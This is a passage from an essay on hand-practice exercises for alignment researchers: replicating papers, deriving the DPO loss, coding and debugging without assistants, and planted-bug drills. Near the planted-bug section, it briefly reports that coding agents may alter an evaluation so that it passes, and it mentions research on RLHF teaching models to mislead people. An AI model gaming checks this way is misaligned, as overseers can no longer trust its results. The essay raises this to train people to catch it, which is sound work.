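Rahtz planned three months of spare-time work and needed eight. The computing cost about $850 and included 442 hours on rented graphics processors. Getting the program to work on a supposedly simple test task took four times as long as writing the code. One fault, in the scaling of rewards and pixel values, took a couple of months to find because the accuracy figure Rahtz was watching looked fine. Later, settings that had seemed to work turned out to succeed in only one run out of three.

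Some runs took ten hours, so trying the first idea that came to mind wasted a day each time. Rahtz made faster progress after switching to thinking for longer and doing fewer runs, with a detailed log of hypotheses and the question each run was meant to answer. Before starting a run, Rahtz also asked how surprising a failure would be, and fixed any problems that came to mind until a failure would be very surprising.

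Much of this has become easier since 2018. A probe on a ready-made language model takes minutes to run, and people have written down many of the details that once took months to discover. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, for example, lists such details from a project that closely matched the learning curves of OpenAI's early work on training language models with human feedback. Reinforcement learning replications can still take as long as Rahtz's eight months, but a truth probe should take much less time.

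The nearest modern figure comes from *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, April 2025). *PaperBench* tested whether AI agents could replicate recent machine learning papers from scratch, and recruited eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in the field as a comparison. On three papers, the best of three human attempts met 41.4% of the weighted grading criteria after 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 model reached 26.6%. The model was ahead in the early hours, but people overtook it after about a day.

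Participants were free to use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so 41.4% is not a result for unaided work. They also had clarifications from the papers' authors and worked on the papers they felt most confident about. Without AI, they would probably have completed less in the same time, though this is a guess. A typical conference paper is evidently too much to repeat in one week, which is a good reason to aim for reproducing a single figure.

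PaperBench's grading scheme is also useful for practice. It gives separate credit for writing the right code, getting it to run and matching the published result. A researcher who runs out of time can use the same three categories to see how far they got.

### How well people check results without AI

The largest direct comparison comes from the AI Replication Games, seven events held in 2024. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to let ChatGPT lead and could not read the article, data or code themselves. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results of a social science paper, find errors in its code and propose further checks.

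| | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Teams without AI found more major errors than AI-assisted teams, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). Major errors were those that could affect the paper's claims, such as a wrongly built variable. The difference in minor errors could well be due to chance. The result for major errors is some support for working through important code without an assistant. But the advantage was concentrated among teams using the statistics program Stata. AI-assisted teams with a lot of AI experience also seemed to find errors faster than the teams without AI, although there were too few of these experienced teams to be sure.

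The Games also tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and agents have since become very good at the first of the three tasks. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, report that the best agent got all 39 tasks right on a test of rerunning published papers' code. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports success in the field Brodeur and colleagues studied.

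Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomized trial in which five people made 50 attempts to reproduce results from 20 papers. They used an AI agent in half the attempts. In the other half, they could search the web but not use generative AI or AI search summaries. Working without AI took 2.11 times as long, and five of the 25 unaided attempts hit the three-hour limit. In 19 of the 25 attempts with an agent, the agent did all the work after the person started it.

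The five people had co-written the study, and nobody checked whether the reproduced results were correct. Still, anyone who only wants to know whether a paper's code runs should now give the job to an agent. The reason to do it by hand is what the person gains, but Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the understanding of code, data and paper that manual work can bring. The Games didn't measure learning either.

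### What the format trains

No experiment has tested whether AI-free replication makes people better researchers. It plausibly trains three skills: reading methods critically, noticing missing details and debugging.

The evidence that unassisted practice builds skill is strongest for debugging. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, participants who coded by hand scored higher on the debugging questions than those who used AI. After replicating a paper, Rahtz also felt much stronger as an engineer and better at recognizing common mistakes in reinforcement learning.

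Repeating a published result almost inherently requires noticing details the paper leaves out. Many coding exercises come with tests and a single correct answer, so they leave the learner few decisions about how to fill such gaps. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* criticizes one course for using exercises with tests and a single correct answer.

Critical reading matters because published alignment results can be wrong in ways that a reader can find only by examining the setup. *Is the evidence in language models learn to mislead humans* re-examined a paper reporting that training on human feedback teaches models to mislead people, and concluded that problems in the experimental setup had probably inflated the effects considerably. It still considered the risk plausible. Someone who has had to decide how to balance city names is more likely to spot such problems, but it is unknown whether the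 skill transfers between types of experiment.

Replication gives little practice in choosing research questions, because the question comes with the paper. Rahtz had hoped to become a better researcher through replication but saw little improvement. Rahtz concluded that reading influential papers and writing critical summaries might have been a better use of the time, and that extending a paper with clean code might be better for people who want both kinds of skill. This is one person's judgment of their own progress, but it fits what replication involves. If people's remaining advantage over AI is in choosing what to work on, replicating papers without AI mostly trains other skills.

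### Where it fails

Many papers' experiments are too large to repeat, and shrinking them can remove the effect. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-7B, sentences about numbers clustered by surface features such as the word "eighty", and difference-of-means probes did worse than other kinds. A researcher who tried the truth probe on that model to save money might get poor results and spend the afternoon looking for a bug. It is safer to choose a paper whose own experiments are small. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a one-layer model that learns to separate true from false statements. The model first memorizes individual facts and only later develops the separation, and a plot of these two stages would make a good central figure for a week's work.

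Knowing the published result can also leave bugs undetected. A researcher who knows that the score should be above 95% will tend to stop debugging once it is, even if a second bug is inflating it. Rahtz once corrected a mistake in the code and found that training no longer worked at all. One remedy is to finish with a test that has no published answer, such as a new set of statements about chemical elements, and to commit to a prediction before running it. Researchers can easily come across other people's solutions too. Starace and colleagues barred participants from the authors' code and from known replications online, and a researcher can write the same ban into the assistance rule.

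Sometimes a replication fails and the researcher cannot tell whether the error is in the original paper or in their own work. Two of the 33 teams without AI in the Replication Games failed to reproduce the results even with the original code and data. In such cases, it helps to have a time limit and a written list of the explanations not yet ruled out.

Setup can use up the whole session. Rahtz lost hours to the software that runs graphics processors, and in Nadgir and colleagues' trial, people said the agent helped usefully with setup in all 25 of its sessions. That makes setup the best part of the work to hand over to an agent. The day before, the agent can install the libraries, download the model and confirm that it produces text, so that the unaided afternoon starts with the dataset.

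## Deriving results by hand

In a hand derivation, the researcher works out an experiment's loss function, the quantity that training is meant to lower, on paper with a calculator but no AI. Someone who repeats an experiment can otherwise copy the formula without asking where it comes from. Hand derivation as a regular practice for alignment researchers is still only a proposal.

The researcher starts by writing down the assumptions, then closes the paper and derives the result, noting beside each line why it follows from the one before. The researcher then checks the result with small made-up numbers, which often catches a wrong sign or a missing factor. The researcher reopens the paper only after this check, compares the two derivations and marks the first line that went wrong. Later lines usually inherit the same error, so the researcher would learn little from correcting each one.

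### Derivations worth doing

Four of the most useful derivations are short. The last two concern attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens.

| Derivation | What it reveals | A quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient: how to change a model so that its average reward rises | Nobody has to differentiate the reward, so it can be a person's verdict. Subtracting the same constant from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged. | Use two possible answers and compare the formula with the effect of a tiny change in one parameter |
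| Backpropagation through a network with one hidden layer | A weight's gradient is its incoming activation times the error that flows back. A hidden unit that has switched off passes no error back, so its own weights learn nothing from that example. | Change one weight by 0.001 and measure the loss again |
| Query-key circuit: which tokens a head attends to | The attention scores depend only on the product of the query and key matrices, so studying either matrix alone can mislead. | Multiply one matrix by 2 and the other by ½; the scores should stay the same |
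| Output-value circuit: what a head passes on | With the attention pattern held fixed, the head's output is a linear function of its input. Where it looks and what it copies are separate questions. | Double the input, keep the pattern, and see whether the output doubles |

### Direct preference optimization, worked in full

Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model to predict those choices, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced both stages with a single loss. Training libraries now include DPO as a ready-made function, so a researcher can use it without seeing the derivation.

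The derivation rests on four assumptions:

- The reference model, usually the model before this training, gives every possible answer some probability.
- The trained model can take on any set of probabilities.
- One reward function lies behind all the choices.
- The chance that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards, in a way that the Bradley–Terry model specifies.

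Write r(x,y) for the reward of answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives that answer. The aim is a high average reward without moving far from the reference model π_ref. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance as the average of log(π/π_ref) over the model's own answers, and β sets the price of moving away. For one prompt, the quantity to maximize is:

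Σ π(y|x) · [ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns this into something to minimize. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms combine:

Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) ] )

This is almost a KL divergence, except that the terms in square brackets don't add up to 1. Call their sum Z(x) and divide by it:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

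The quantity to minimize is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The model π does not affect Z(x), and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the best model is π*.

A first check can use two answers with rewards 1 and 0, a reference model that gives each of them half the time, and β = 1. Under the formula, the model gives the better answer 73% of the time, which scores 0.62 on the original objective. Staying with the reference model would score 0.50, and always giving the better answer would score 0.31.

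The next step is to solve for the reward by taking logarithms:

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute for a language model. Fortunately, the Bradley–Terry model needs only a difference between rewards. If y_w is the answer the person chose and y_l the one they rejected, then:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

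Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, with the model in training, π_θ, in place of π*:

loss = −log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

If the model still matches the reference, both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log(½) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. With β = 0.1 and log-ratios of +0.5 for the chosen answer and −0.5 for the rejected one, the loss is −log σ(0.1) ≈ 0.644. Someone who gets 0.744 has swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

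A third pair of log-ratios, −1 and −2, also gives a loss of 0.644, although the chosen answer is now only 37% as likely as it was under the reference model. The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so it can fall during training even as the chosen answer becomes less likely. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) reports that researchers have seen this happen in real training.

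When a hand derivation disagrees with the source, the error may be in the source. Rafailov and colleagues state the gradient of the loss correctly in their main text, with the most weight on pairs that the model ranks wrongly. The first line of the appendix derivation swaps the chosen and rejected answers, so its final formula gives the most weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly. A numerical check supports the main text. When the term inside σ rises from 0.10 to 0.11, the loss falls by about 0.0047, a slope of 0.47. The main text's formula gives 0.475, while the appendix's gives 0.525. The published code has the answers in the right order, so the error does not affect it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) has a shorter version of the main derivation that can serve as a second source.

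### What the library function hides

A small change in β, which is just a setting in a library, can have a large effect on the trained model. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. Suppose 73% of people prefer one answer to another, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. The loss is lowest when β times the difference in log-ratios is also 1, so with β = 0.1 that difference has to be 10. The odds of the preferred answer against the other one are then about 22,000 times what they were in the reference model, so a fairly mild preference can become near certainty. With β = 0.5, the odds are about seven times the reference odds.

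If everyone in the data prefers the same answer, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, whatever the value of β, so no finite gap is large enough. This is common because many datasets contain only one judgment of each pair. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) summarizes a warning by Azar and colleagues that this kind of problem may lead DPO to always give the same answer. Their alternative, identity preference optimization, replaces the reward with the probability of being preferred. That probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty for leaving the reference model always has some effect. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) also describes the method as a remedy for overfitting.

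The assumption of a single reward function is easy to miss in code, because the function call includes nothing about people. Suppose 60% of users value answer A at 0.6 and answer B at 0.5, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. If people choose fairly consistently, the first group might pick A 88% of the time and the second almost never. A then wins 53% of the comparisons, so DPO favours it, although B is worth 0.70 on average and A only 0.36. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses the term "mythical user" for the imaginary person whose preferences the single reward describes. It proves that both RLHF and DPO can leave real users much worse off on average than the best available model would.

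The assumption that the model can assign any set of probabilities to the answers also fails, since a real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three answers worth 1, 2 and 0, and a model with a single parameter θ that gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO raises θ to favour the first, which also makes the second answer, the best one, less likely. With β = 10, θ settles near 0.1 and the average reward drops from 1 to about 0.97, even with unlimited error-free data. RLHF could not have lowered the average reward with the same model.

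Rafailov and colleagues state this assumption only briefly, in an appendix. A researcher who has to write "this holds for any π" beside a line of their own derivation is more likely to wonder whether it holds for their model.

### Evidence from teaching

Studies of learners provide some support for two parts of the exercise, explaining each step and attempting a problem before seeing the solution. None of the studies included alignment researchers, and most took place in schools and universities.

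*Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (Clearing House Unterricht, Technical University of Munich, 2023) summarizes a meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues of studies that prompted learners to explain material to themselves. The average gain was g = 0.55, which can be read much like Cohen's d. The summary reports gains of 0.79 for people studying a text, 0.48 for those solving problems and 0.36 for those studying worked examples. The studies compared learning with and without prompts, so they support writing a reason beside each line. They do not show that deriving a formula teaches more than reading its derivation and explaining each step.

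The results for mathematics alone are weaker. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017) found small to moderate gains on tests taken immediately, but much more limited evidence that the gains last or appear in ordinary classrooms. The immediate gains were larger when learners had help producing good explanations.

The main evidence for attempting the problem first is a 2021 meta-analysis by Sinha and Kapur of 166 comparisons, nearly three-quarters of them in mathematics and physics. UT Austin's *Instruction Then Problem-Solving, or Vice Versa?* describes the results. Students who tried a problem before being taught did better on tests of concepts and transfer than students who were taught first (g = 0.36, 95% interval 0.20 to 0.51). The order made no difference on tests of procedures (g = −0.03). So the exercise may be better for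 understanding what β does than for becoming fast at algebra.

The advantage was larger in studies where the teaching built on the students' own attempts. This fits the advice to mark the first wrong step instead of just reading the correct version, although those studies differed in other ways. Hints during the attempt seem to matter little. *From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021) combined 118 comparisons and found no clear difference between attempts with and without such support (g = −0.08), so someone stuck on the Z(x) term can probably look at one line of the source without spoiling the session.

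Experienced researchers may need a different order. In *Does Instruction-First or Problem-Solving-First Depend on Learners' Prior Knowledge?*, He, Fiorella and Lemons (2025) ran the same biochemistry lesson with two groups of undergraduates. Among 367 introductory students, those who tried the problem first scored higher on similar problems afterwards, 6.3 points out of 24 against 5.1. Among 138 students who knew more about the topic, those who had the lesson first scored higher, 10.7 against 9.5. The order made no clear difference to scores on less similar problems in either group.

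The more advanced students still could not solve most of the problems, so they were not experts. Even so, a researcher who knows some probability theory but has never seen DPO might do better by reading the derivation first and repeating it with the paper closed a few days later. That would be recall practice, which is supported by different and rather stronger evidence than attempting an unfamiliar problem.

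### Whether AI makes the exercise redundant

AI systems now prove major theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove, and a current model can derive the DPO loss in seconds. Anyone who only needs a correct derivation is better off asking a model for it and checking the result with software.

Proponents of hand derivation can reply that its purpose is to train judgment about whether a formula matches the intended aim. A proof checker can confirm that the DPO loss follows from its assumptions, but not that a single reward function describes a company's users or that the developers wanted a 73% preference to become near certainty.

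Code can run without errors and still compute something other than what the programmer intended. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, examined how programmers implement the penalty for moving away from a reference model. A common approach is to sample an answer, use it to estimate the KL divergence from the reference model, and let the software differentiate the estimate. The estimate is correct on average, but its gradient isn't, because the software ignores how changing the model changes the probability of sampling each answer.

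A small example is enough to see the error. Suppose a model gives two answers with probabilities of 80% and 20%, while the reference model gives each half the time. If the parameter is the log-odds of the first answer, raising it changes the two log-probabilities at rates of 0.2 and −0.8. With the simplest estimate, the software's average gradient is:

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0

The penalty therefore has no effect on average. The correct gradient multiplies each term by the answer's log-ratio, which is 0.47 for the first answer and −0.92 for the second:

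0.8 × 0.2 × 0.47 + 0.2 × (−0.8) × (−0.92) ≈ 0.22

In a small test by Tang and Munos, a model trained with the faulty version drifted further from its target. A more popular estimate restrains the model, but it penalizes the divergence measured in the opposite direction, so training produces a different model from the intended one. Tang and Munos warn that such mistakes may affect TRL and Open Instruct, two open-source projects for training language models.

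This is good evidence that a few lines of algebra can catch errors in widely used code written by specialists, but it isn't evidence that practising derivations makes a researcher better at catching them. Tang and Munos were already experts, and no study has compared researchers who derive their formulas with researchers who only read them. Findings on transfer are also mixed, since Sinha and Kapur found gains where He and colleagues found none. An AI model might also spot the faulty gradient if asked to compare the code with the intended penalty, though someone would first have to suspect a difference.

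The case for deriving by hand is strongest for formulas that define what a researcher's own experiment rewards or penalizes. Before deriving such a formula, the researcher could write one sentence describing the behaviour it should encourage. Afterwards, an AI agent could search for behaviour that scores well on the formula but conflicts with that description.

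## Writing and debugging experiment code without an assistant

Once a researcher has the right formula, they still have to turn it into code. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) that neural network training "fails silently". A misconfigured model usually still trains but works a bit worse.

People can practise catching such mistakes by filling in blank functions that automatic tests then check, building a small system from an empty file, or looking for a bug that a colleague has planted. Courses already use the first two exercises, but for alignment researchers, planted bugs are only a proposal.

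### Blank functions with automatic tests

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineering Accelerator, is a five-week course in London that teaches the programming side of AI safety research. A typical day has a morning lecture, then six or seven hours of pair programming.

Each pair works through a notebook that breaks a method into small functions and describes what each one should do, but leaves the body blank. For example, one function might take the queries and keys of an attention head and return a score for every pair of tokens. The participants write the body, run a test and revise the code until it passes. If they get stuck, they can ask a teaching assistant or look at the solution.

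*How to work through the ARENA program on your own* (2025), a guide by a former participant, has sensible advice about using solutions. A learner stuck on something as important as attention should work out what information is missing, take only that from the solution and finish the rest alone. For logging results to a tracking service, the guide suggests just reading the solution and remembering it. One reader replied that a language model could do the logging and plotting.

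Tests give fast feedback, but they also spare learners from working out how to check that their code is right. In ARENA's week on evaluations, which measure what AI models can do and how they behave, participants often found that the exercises gave less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track. Some wanted more guidance on baselines and statistical significance. Having less feedback and guidance is frustrating in a course, but it is much closer to real research.

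Writing exercises may be better practice than solving them. According to *How ARENA course material gets made*, the writer replicates and understands a result before turning it into exercises. Members of a research team could do the same, taking turns writing exercises for one another.

ARENA has become more relaxed about participants using AI assistants. It used to advise them to work without GitHub Copilot, partly because they needed to know exactly which matrices attention multiplies. *New ARENA material*, the February 2026 announcement of its new exercises, leans towards having participants use language models to get through the material faster and complete only selected exercises themselves. Agentic coding was among the new topics that participants in the next course requested most often.

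### What ARENA's ratings show

ARENA asks participants to rate their confidence out of 10 before and after the course. The table shows the average ratings from two courses in 2026. DQN and PPO are reinforcement learning methods, and developers have used PPO to train language models on human feedback.

| Building this from scratch | ARENA 7.0 (January–February, 29 people) | ARENA 8.0 (May–June, 26 people) |
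|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer, a minimal version of the network behind language models | Not reported | 6.6 → 9.2 |
| DQN agent | 6.1 → 9.3 | 3.3 → 7.9 |
| PPO agent | 5.5 → 9.0 | 2.9 → 7.6 |

These are large increases, and participants valued the course. One said the day spent building GPT-2 felt like "months of work in just a few hours". But the ratings measure confidence, which can change without any change in skill.

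On PPO, for example, the later group gained more than the earlier one (4.7 points against 3.5) but finished lower. These ratings don't show which group would build a better agent. ARENA suspects that the later group started low because it included many doctoral candidates from other fields, who were especially conscious of how much they had to learn, so the starting ratings may partly reflect modesty.

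ARENA also asked participants afterwards whether their first ratings had been accurate. Most of the later group thought so, while a significant minority said they had underestimated themselves and two people said they had overestimated. These answers rely on the same self-judgment as the ratings. In its report on the earlier course, ARENA acknowledged that self-assessment is an imperfect way to measure improvement.

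Even if the ratings are accurate, they don't show how much of the gain came from the course, because there was no comparison group. People who can set aside five weeks would probably have learned some of the material anyway. The later group guessed that studying the same content alone would have taken about 9.6 weeks. ARENA also didn't compare people who coded by hand with people who used an assistant, so its ratings provide no evidence that unassisted practice works better. Testing that would take a randomized trial like Shen and Tamkin's. ARENA already has part of what it would need for such a trial, because it gives applicants a coding test.

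### Building from an empty file

A researcher who starts from an empty file also has to decide which functions the program needs. Stanford's CS336, where students build a language model from scratch, comes close to this. They get minimal scaffolding and write at least ten times as much code as in other classes. The first assignment covers the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the model itself, and the optimizer (which adjusts the model's weights during training).

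Stanford's CS336 has automatic tests. In the 2024 version of the assignment, all the tests failed until students wrote short functions connecting them to their own programs. Students could therefore organize their code as they liked and still find out whether it worked.

The course allows students to ask a chatbot about concepts or low-level programming, but not to use it to solve the problem. The staff strongly encourage students to turn off AI autocompletion because they have found that it makes it much harder to engage deeply with the material. The course also provides a file instructing AI coding assistants to explain and guide but not to complete assignments (Stanford, 2026). A research team could add a similar file to its practice projects, although anyone could delete it.

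A researcher can do a small version of this in a day or two. Computing power is rarely the obstacle, since the staff's solution to Stanford's *CS336 Assignment 1 Basics* takes under five minutes on a high-end Apple chip to train a model that writes reasonably fluent text.

Karpathy advises starting with slow, obvious code that uses ordinary loops, then replacing the loops one at a time and checking that the output stays the same. The next check is to train on as few as two examples until the loss reaches its lowest possible value, which shows that the model can learn at all. The researcher can then move to real data and add parts gradually. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 34b*, Thomas (2026) started with a bigram model, which predicts each token from the previous one alone, and added one component at a time until it was a full GPT-2. If a result gets worse after such a step, the component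 just added is the likely cause.

Reinforcement learning code needs different checks, because a failing agent might have a bug or might need more training. AgileRL's *Probe Environments* provides tiny tasks with known answers. The simplest has one observation, one action and a reward of 1, so the agent should learn that the situation is worth exactly 1. If a handwritten PPO agent settles on 0.6, there is no point in trying it on harder tasks.

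### Predicting the number before running the code

Writing down the expected result before running the code is one of the most useful habits in all three formats. Calvin University's *MNIST with PyTorch* teaches this with a model that sorts images into ten classes. Before writing the code, students estimate an untrained model's accuracy and loss, which should be about 10% and ln 10 ≈ 2.30.

The same reasoning works for a language model. Its loss on one token is:

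loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. An untrained model hasn't learned which tokens are more likely, so it should give each a probability of about 1/50,257, and the loss should start near ln 50,257 ≈ 10.8. A much higher loss would suggest that the initial weights are too large, while a much lower one might mean that the script has loaded a trained model by mistake.

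The researcher also needs to predict the loss at the end of training, and the best source is a similar model trained on similar text. Thomas's model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, reached a loss of 3.42 on text it had not seen, and OpenAI's original model scored 3.50 on the same text. A loss of 3.42 means that the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave the correct tokens was about 3%. Someone training a smaller model on the same kind of text might predict a final loss of about 4 and decide in advance to treat anything below 3 as a bug.

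Suppose the programmer makes the common mistake of forgetting to shift the targets. The model should predict each token from those before it, so the target at each position should be the next token in the input. Calvin University's *Implementing self-attention* does this by using every token except the last as input and every token except the first as targets. Without the shift, the model only has to repeat the token it has just read.

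| Text the model has read | Correct target | Target without the shift |
|---|---|---|
| The | cat | The |
| The cat | sat | cat |
| The cat sat | on | sat |

This bug becomes obvious only when training on the full dataset, where the loss drops past 3.42 and keeps falling towards zero. A loss of 0.05 would mean giving the correct token a probability of about 95%, which no model can do on ordinary unseen text. The starting loss doesn't reliably reveal the bug, because an untrained model hasn't learned to copy and may still score close to 10.8. Training on two examples doesn't reveal it either, because the loss should approach zero there anyway. A researcher who hadn't predicted the loss might see a smooth, falling curve and think the training was going well.

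Another likely cause of a loss near zero is that the programmer forgot the mask that hides later tokens from the model. To tell a missing mask from a missing shift, the researcher can take the output that the script scores against the fifth token and use gradients to find which input tokens affect it. In a correct script, only the first four do. If the fifth does too but no later ones do, the shift is missing. If the sixth and seventh also do, the mask is missing. A quicker test for the missing shift is to have the model continue "The cat sat". If the shift is missing, the model will probably write "sat sat sat".

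The opposite mistake, shifting the targets twice, is harder to catch. Some libraries shift them automatically, so a programmer who also shifts them by hand trains the model to predict two tokens ahead. The loss ends up too high, but it is easy to assume the model needs more training. The programmer would notice the error only with a fairly precise prediction of what the loss should be.

### Bugs planted by a colleague

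In a planted-bug drill, a colleague breaks a working script and the researcher has to find the fault. A session could run like this:

1. The colleague runs the correct script and saves its results.
2. The colleague makes one change that affects the results but doesn't crash the program, and removes the version history.
3. The researcher reads the script and writes down what each stage should produce.
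4. The researcher runs it, compares the results with those predictions, and records each suspected cause along with a test that could rule it out.
5. After an hour, or once the researcher has named the faulty line and predicted how fixing it will change the results, the colleague reveals the bug.
6. They discuss which earlier check would have caught it.

The colleague should sometimes hand over a script with no bug. If every script has a bug, the researcher knows in advance that something is wrong and never has to decide that a result is sound. They wouldn't know this in advance about an agent's experiment.

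Karpathy's *Recipe* is a good source of bugs to plant.

| Planted bug | Why it is easy to miss | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The script limits the size of the loss instead of the gradients | Training still works but ignores the most unusual examples | Look at the examples with the highest loss |
| The script mirrors an image but leaves its "left" or "right" label unchanged | The model can learn to detect mirrored images and still do quite well | Display the data just before it enters the model |
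| A wrong reshaping step mixes several examples together | The model learns to ignore the other examples | Check that each output depends only on its own example |
| A learning-rate schedule copied from another project ends too early | The model seems to have learned all it can | Keep the learning rate constant and run it again |

Researchers who mostly check agents' work should also practise on the faults that agents introduce. *New ARENA material* warns that agents that keep revising their code may change an evaluation so that it passes. A colleague could plant a similar fault by making the grading function accept nearly correct answers.

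The nearest documented exercise is also in ARENA's new material. Participants get a failed steering experiment (an attempt to change a model's behaviour by altering its activations) and have to explain what went wrong inside the model. This is good practice in diagnosing failures but not in detecting them, because participants already know the experiment failed.

No study has tested planted-bug drills on alignment researchers. The best argument for them comes from Shen and Tamkin's trial, in which the people who coded by hand ran into more errors and did better on the debugging questions. Drills let people encounter subtle errors far more often than they would in their own code.

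### What is worth doing by hand

These formats plausibly train researchers to trace an error to its source and to know what correct output looks like, both of which they need for checking experiments. These skills should stay useful even to a researcher who never writes another training loop, because someone still has to notice when a result, such as a loss of 0.05, is impossible for the experiment being run.

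Memorizing syntax is mostly a waste of time. A researcher who spends 20 minutes trying to remember the order of a function's arguments learns almost nothing about whether an experiment is sound, and could look the order up in the documentation in seconds. The same applies to plotting, logging and installing software. In most sessions, it would be sensible for researchers to use documentation throughout and let an agent write the plotting code, but to write the data preparation, loss and scoring code themselves, because silent errors do the most damage there.

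Someone who wants to write code fluently for its own sake, or for an interview without AI, has a better reason to practise syntax.

### Whether learners should code by hand at all

Neel Nanda and BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, seem to give newcomers opposite advice. In September 2025, Nanda told people working through tutorials such as ARENA's to use a chatbot only as a tutor and not to copy its code. He advised them to try a new library themselves first and turn to AI when stuck. BlueDot's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* tells people on a 30-hour project to have AI write all the code.

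Nanda and BlueDot are mostly talking about different situations. Nanda's warning about coding with AI is for people learning a tool. For research itself, Nanda considers AI a core part of coding and thinks it is a mistake to do without it. BlueDot accepts that writing every line oneself is sometimes appropriate, but not during a short research project. It argues that 30 hours is too little to learn both engineering and research, and that faster coding leaves more time for experiments and writing. Someone could reasonably spend a month doing tutorials by hand and then let an agent code their first project.

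BlueDot and Nanda still disagree about how to check the code. BlueDot suggests asking the model that wrote the code to summarize it, then questioning the model until the researcher is confident that the code does what they intended. Nanda recommends rewriting key experiments by hand before publishing them. BlueDot's method is much faster and will catch many misunderstandings, but the model may miss its own bug again, and a fluent explanation can make the researcher confident anyway. Asking a different model would help somewhat. Comparing the results with a prediction is better still and takes only minutes.

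BlueDot and Nanda also disagree about which skills to learn first. BlueDot wants a short project to develop research taste, or good judgment about which experiments to run and which hypotheses to test. Nanda thinks taste takes months to develop, and tells beginners to set it aside at first and start with skills that give feedback within minutes or hours, including writing, running and debugging experiments. Neither has data to support their order. BlueDot's case has probably become stronger since 2025, as agents have taken over most of the coding. However, a beginner who can't tell a real result from a bug will learn the wrong lessons from each experiment, no matter how many they run.

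### Programmers who stopped writing code

Experienced programmers have a different concern, skill decay, and Karpathy has given the best-known account of it. According to *Karpathy on Claude Code*, he wrote about 80% of his code by hand or with autocompletion in November 2025, and agents wrote about 80% of it in December. In a January 2026 post quoted in *LLM Coding Notes*, he said his ability to write code manually was "slowly starting to atrophy". By 21 March, he had not written a line of code in months, according to *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026).

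If Karpathy's impression is right, some fluency in writing code can fade within about two months, even after two decades of programming. But he is one person, and he did not test his fluency before or after. He regards judging code as a separate ability, so a researcher could lose fluency in writing code and still be good at finding bugs.

Other programmers describe losing understanding more than fluency. Boykis (2026) described having "brain fog" after a session with an agent. Boykis now writes the first version of a program alone, asks the agent to review it, and makes each change by hand. CivAI's *Onboarding as a programmer in late 2025* describes joining a team with the help of a coding assistant that could answer most of the questions a newcomer would once have asked a colleague. The assistant let the writer contribute in more depth early on, but the writer also noted that trying to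 work out an answer before asking someone helps a programmer remember it.

Some people have kept coding without AI. *Last Week on My Mac* (The Eclectic Light Company, 2026) describes forty years of learning to code, which its writer enjoys as a creative activity and sees no reason to hand over to an AI. Enjoyment may maintain a skill more reliably than a training plan, but it is little help to researchers who never liked programming and were glad to stop.

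## Designing experiments before consulting AI

A researcher who codes an experiment by hand may still have taken the design from an AI model. Designing experiments before consulting AI has so far only been proposed as a regular practice for alignment researchers, but most of the exercises below adapt researchers' published advice.

### Four exercises

One exercise starts from a published paper. In *My Research Process*, Neel Nanda advises people to predict a paper's methods, results and limitations before reading them. A session could run like this:

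1. A colleague copies out the paper's question and says which models and how much computing power were available, but leaves out the abstract, which usually gives the method away.
2. The researcher spends 40 minutes writing a one-page design, including a result that would count against the hypothesis.
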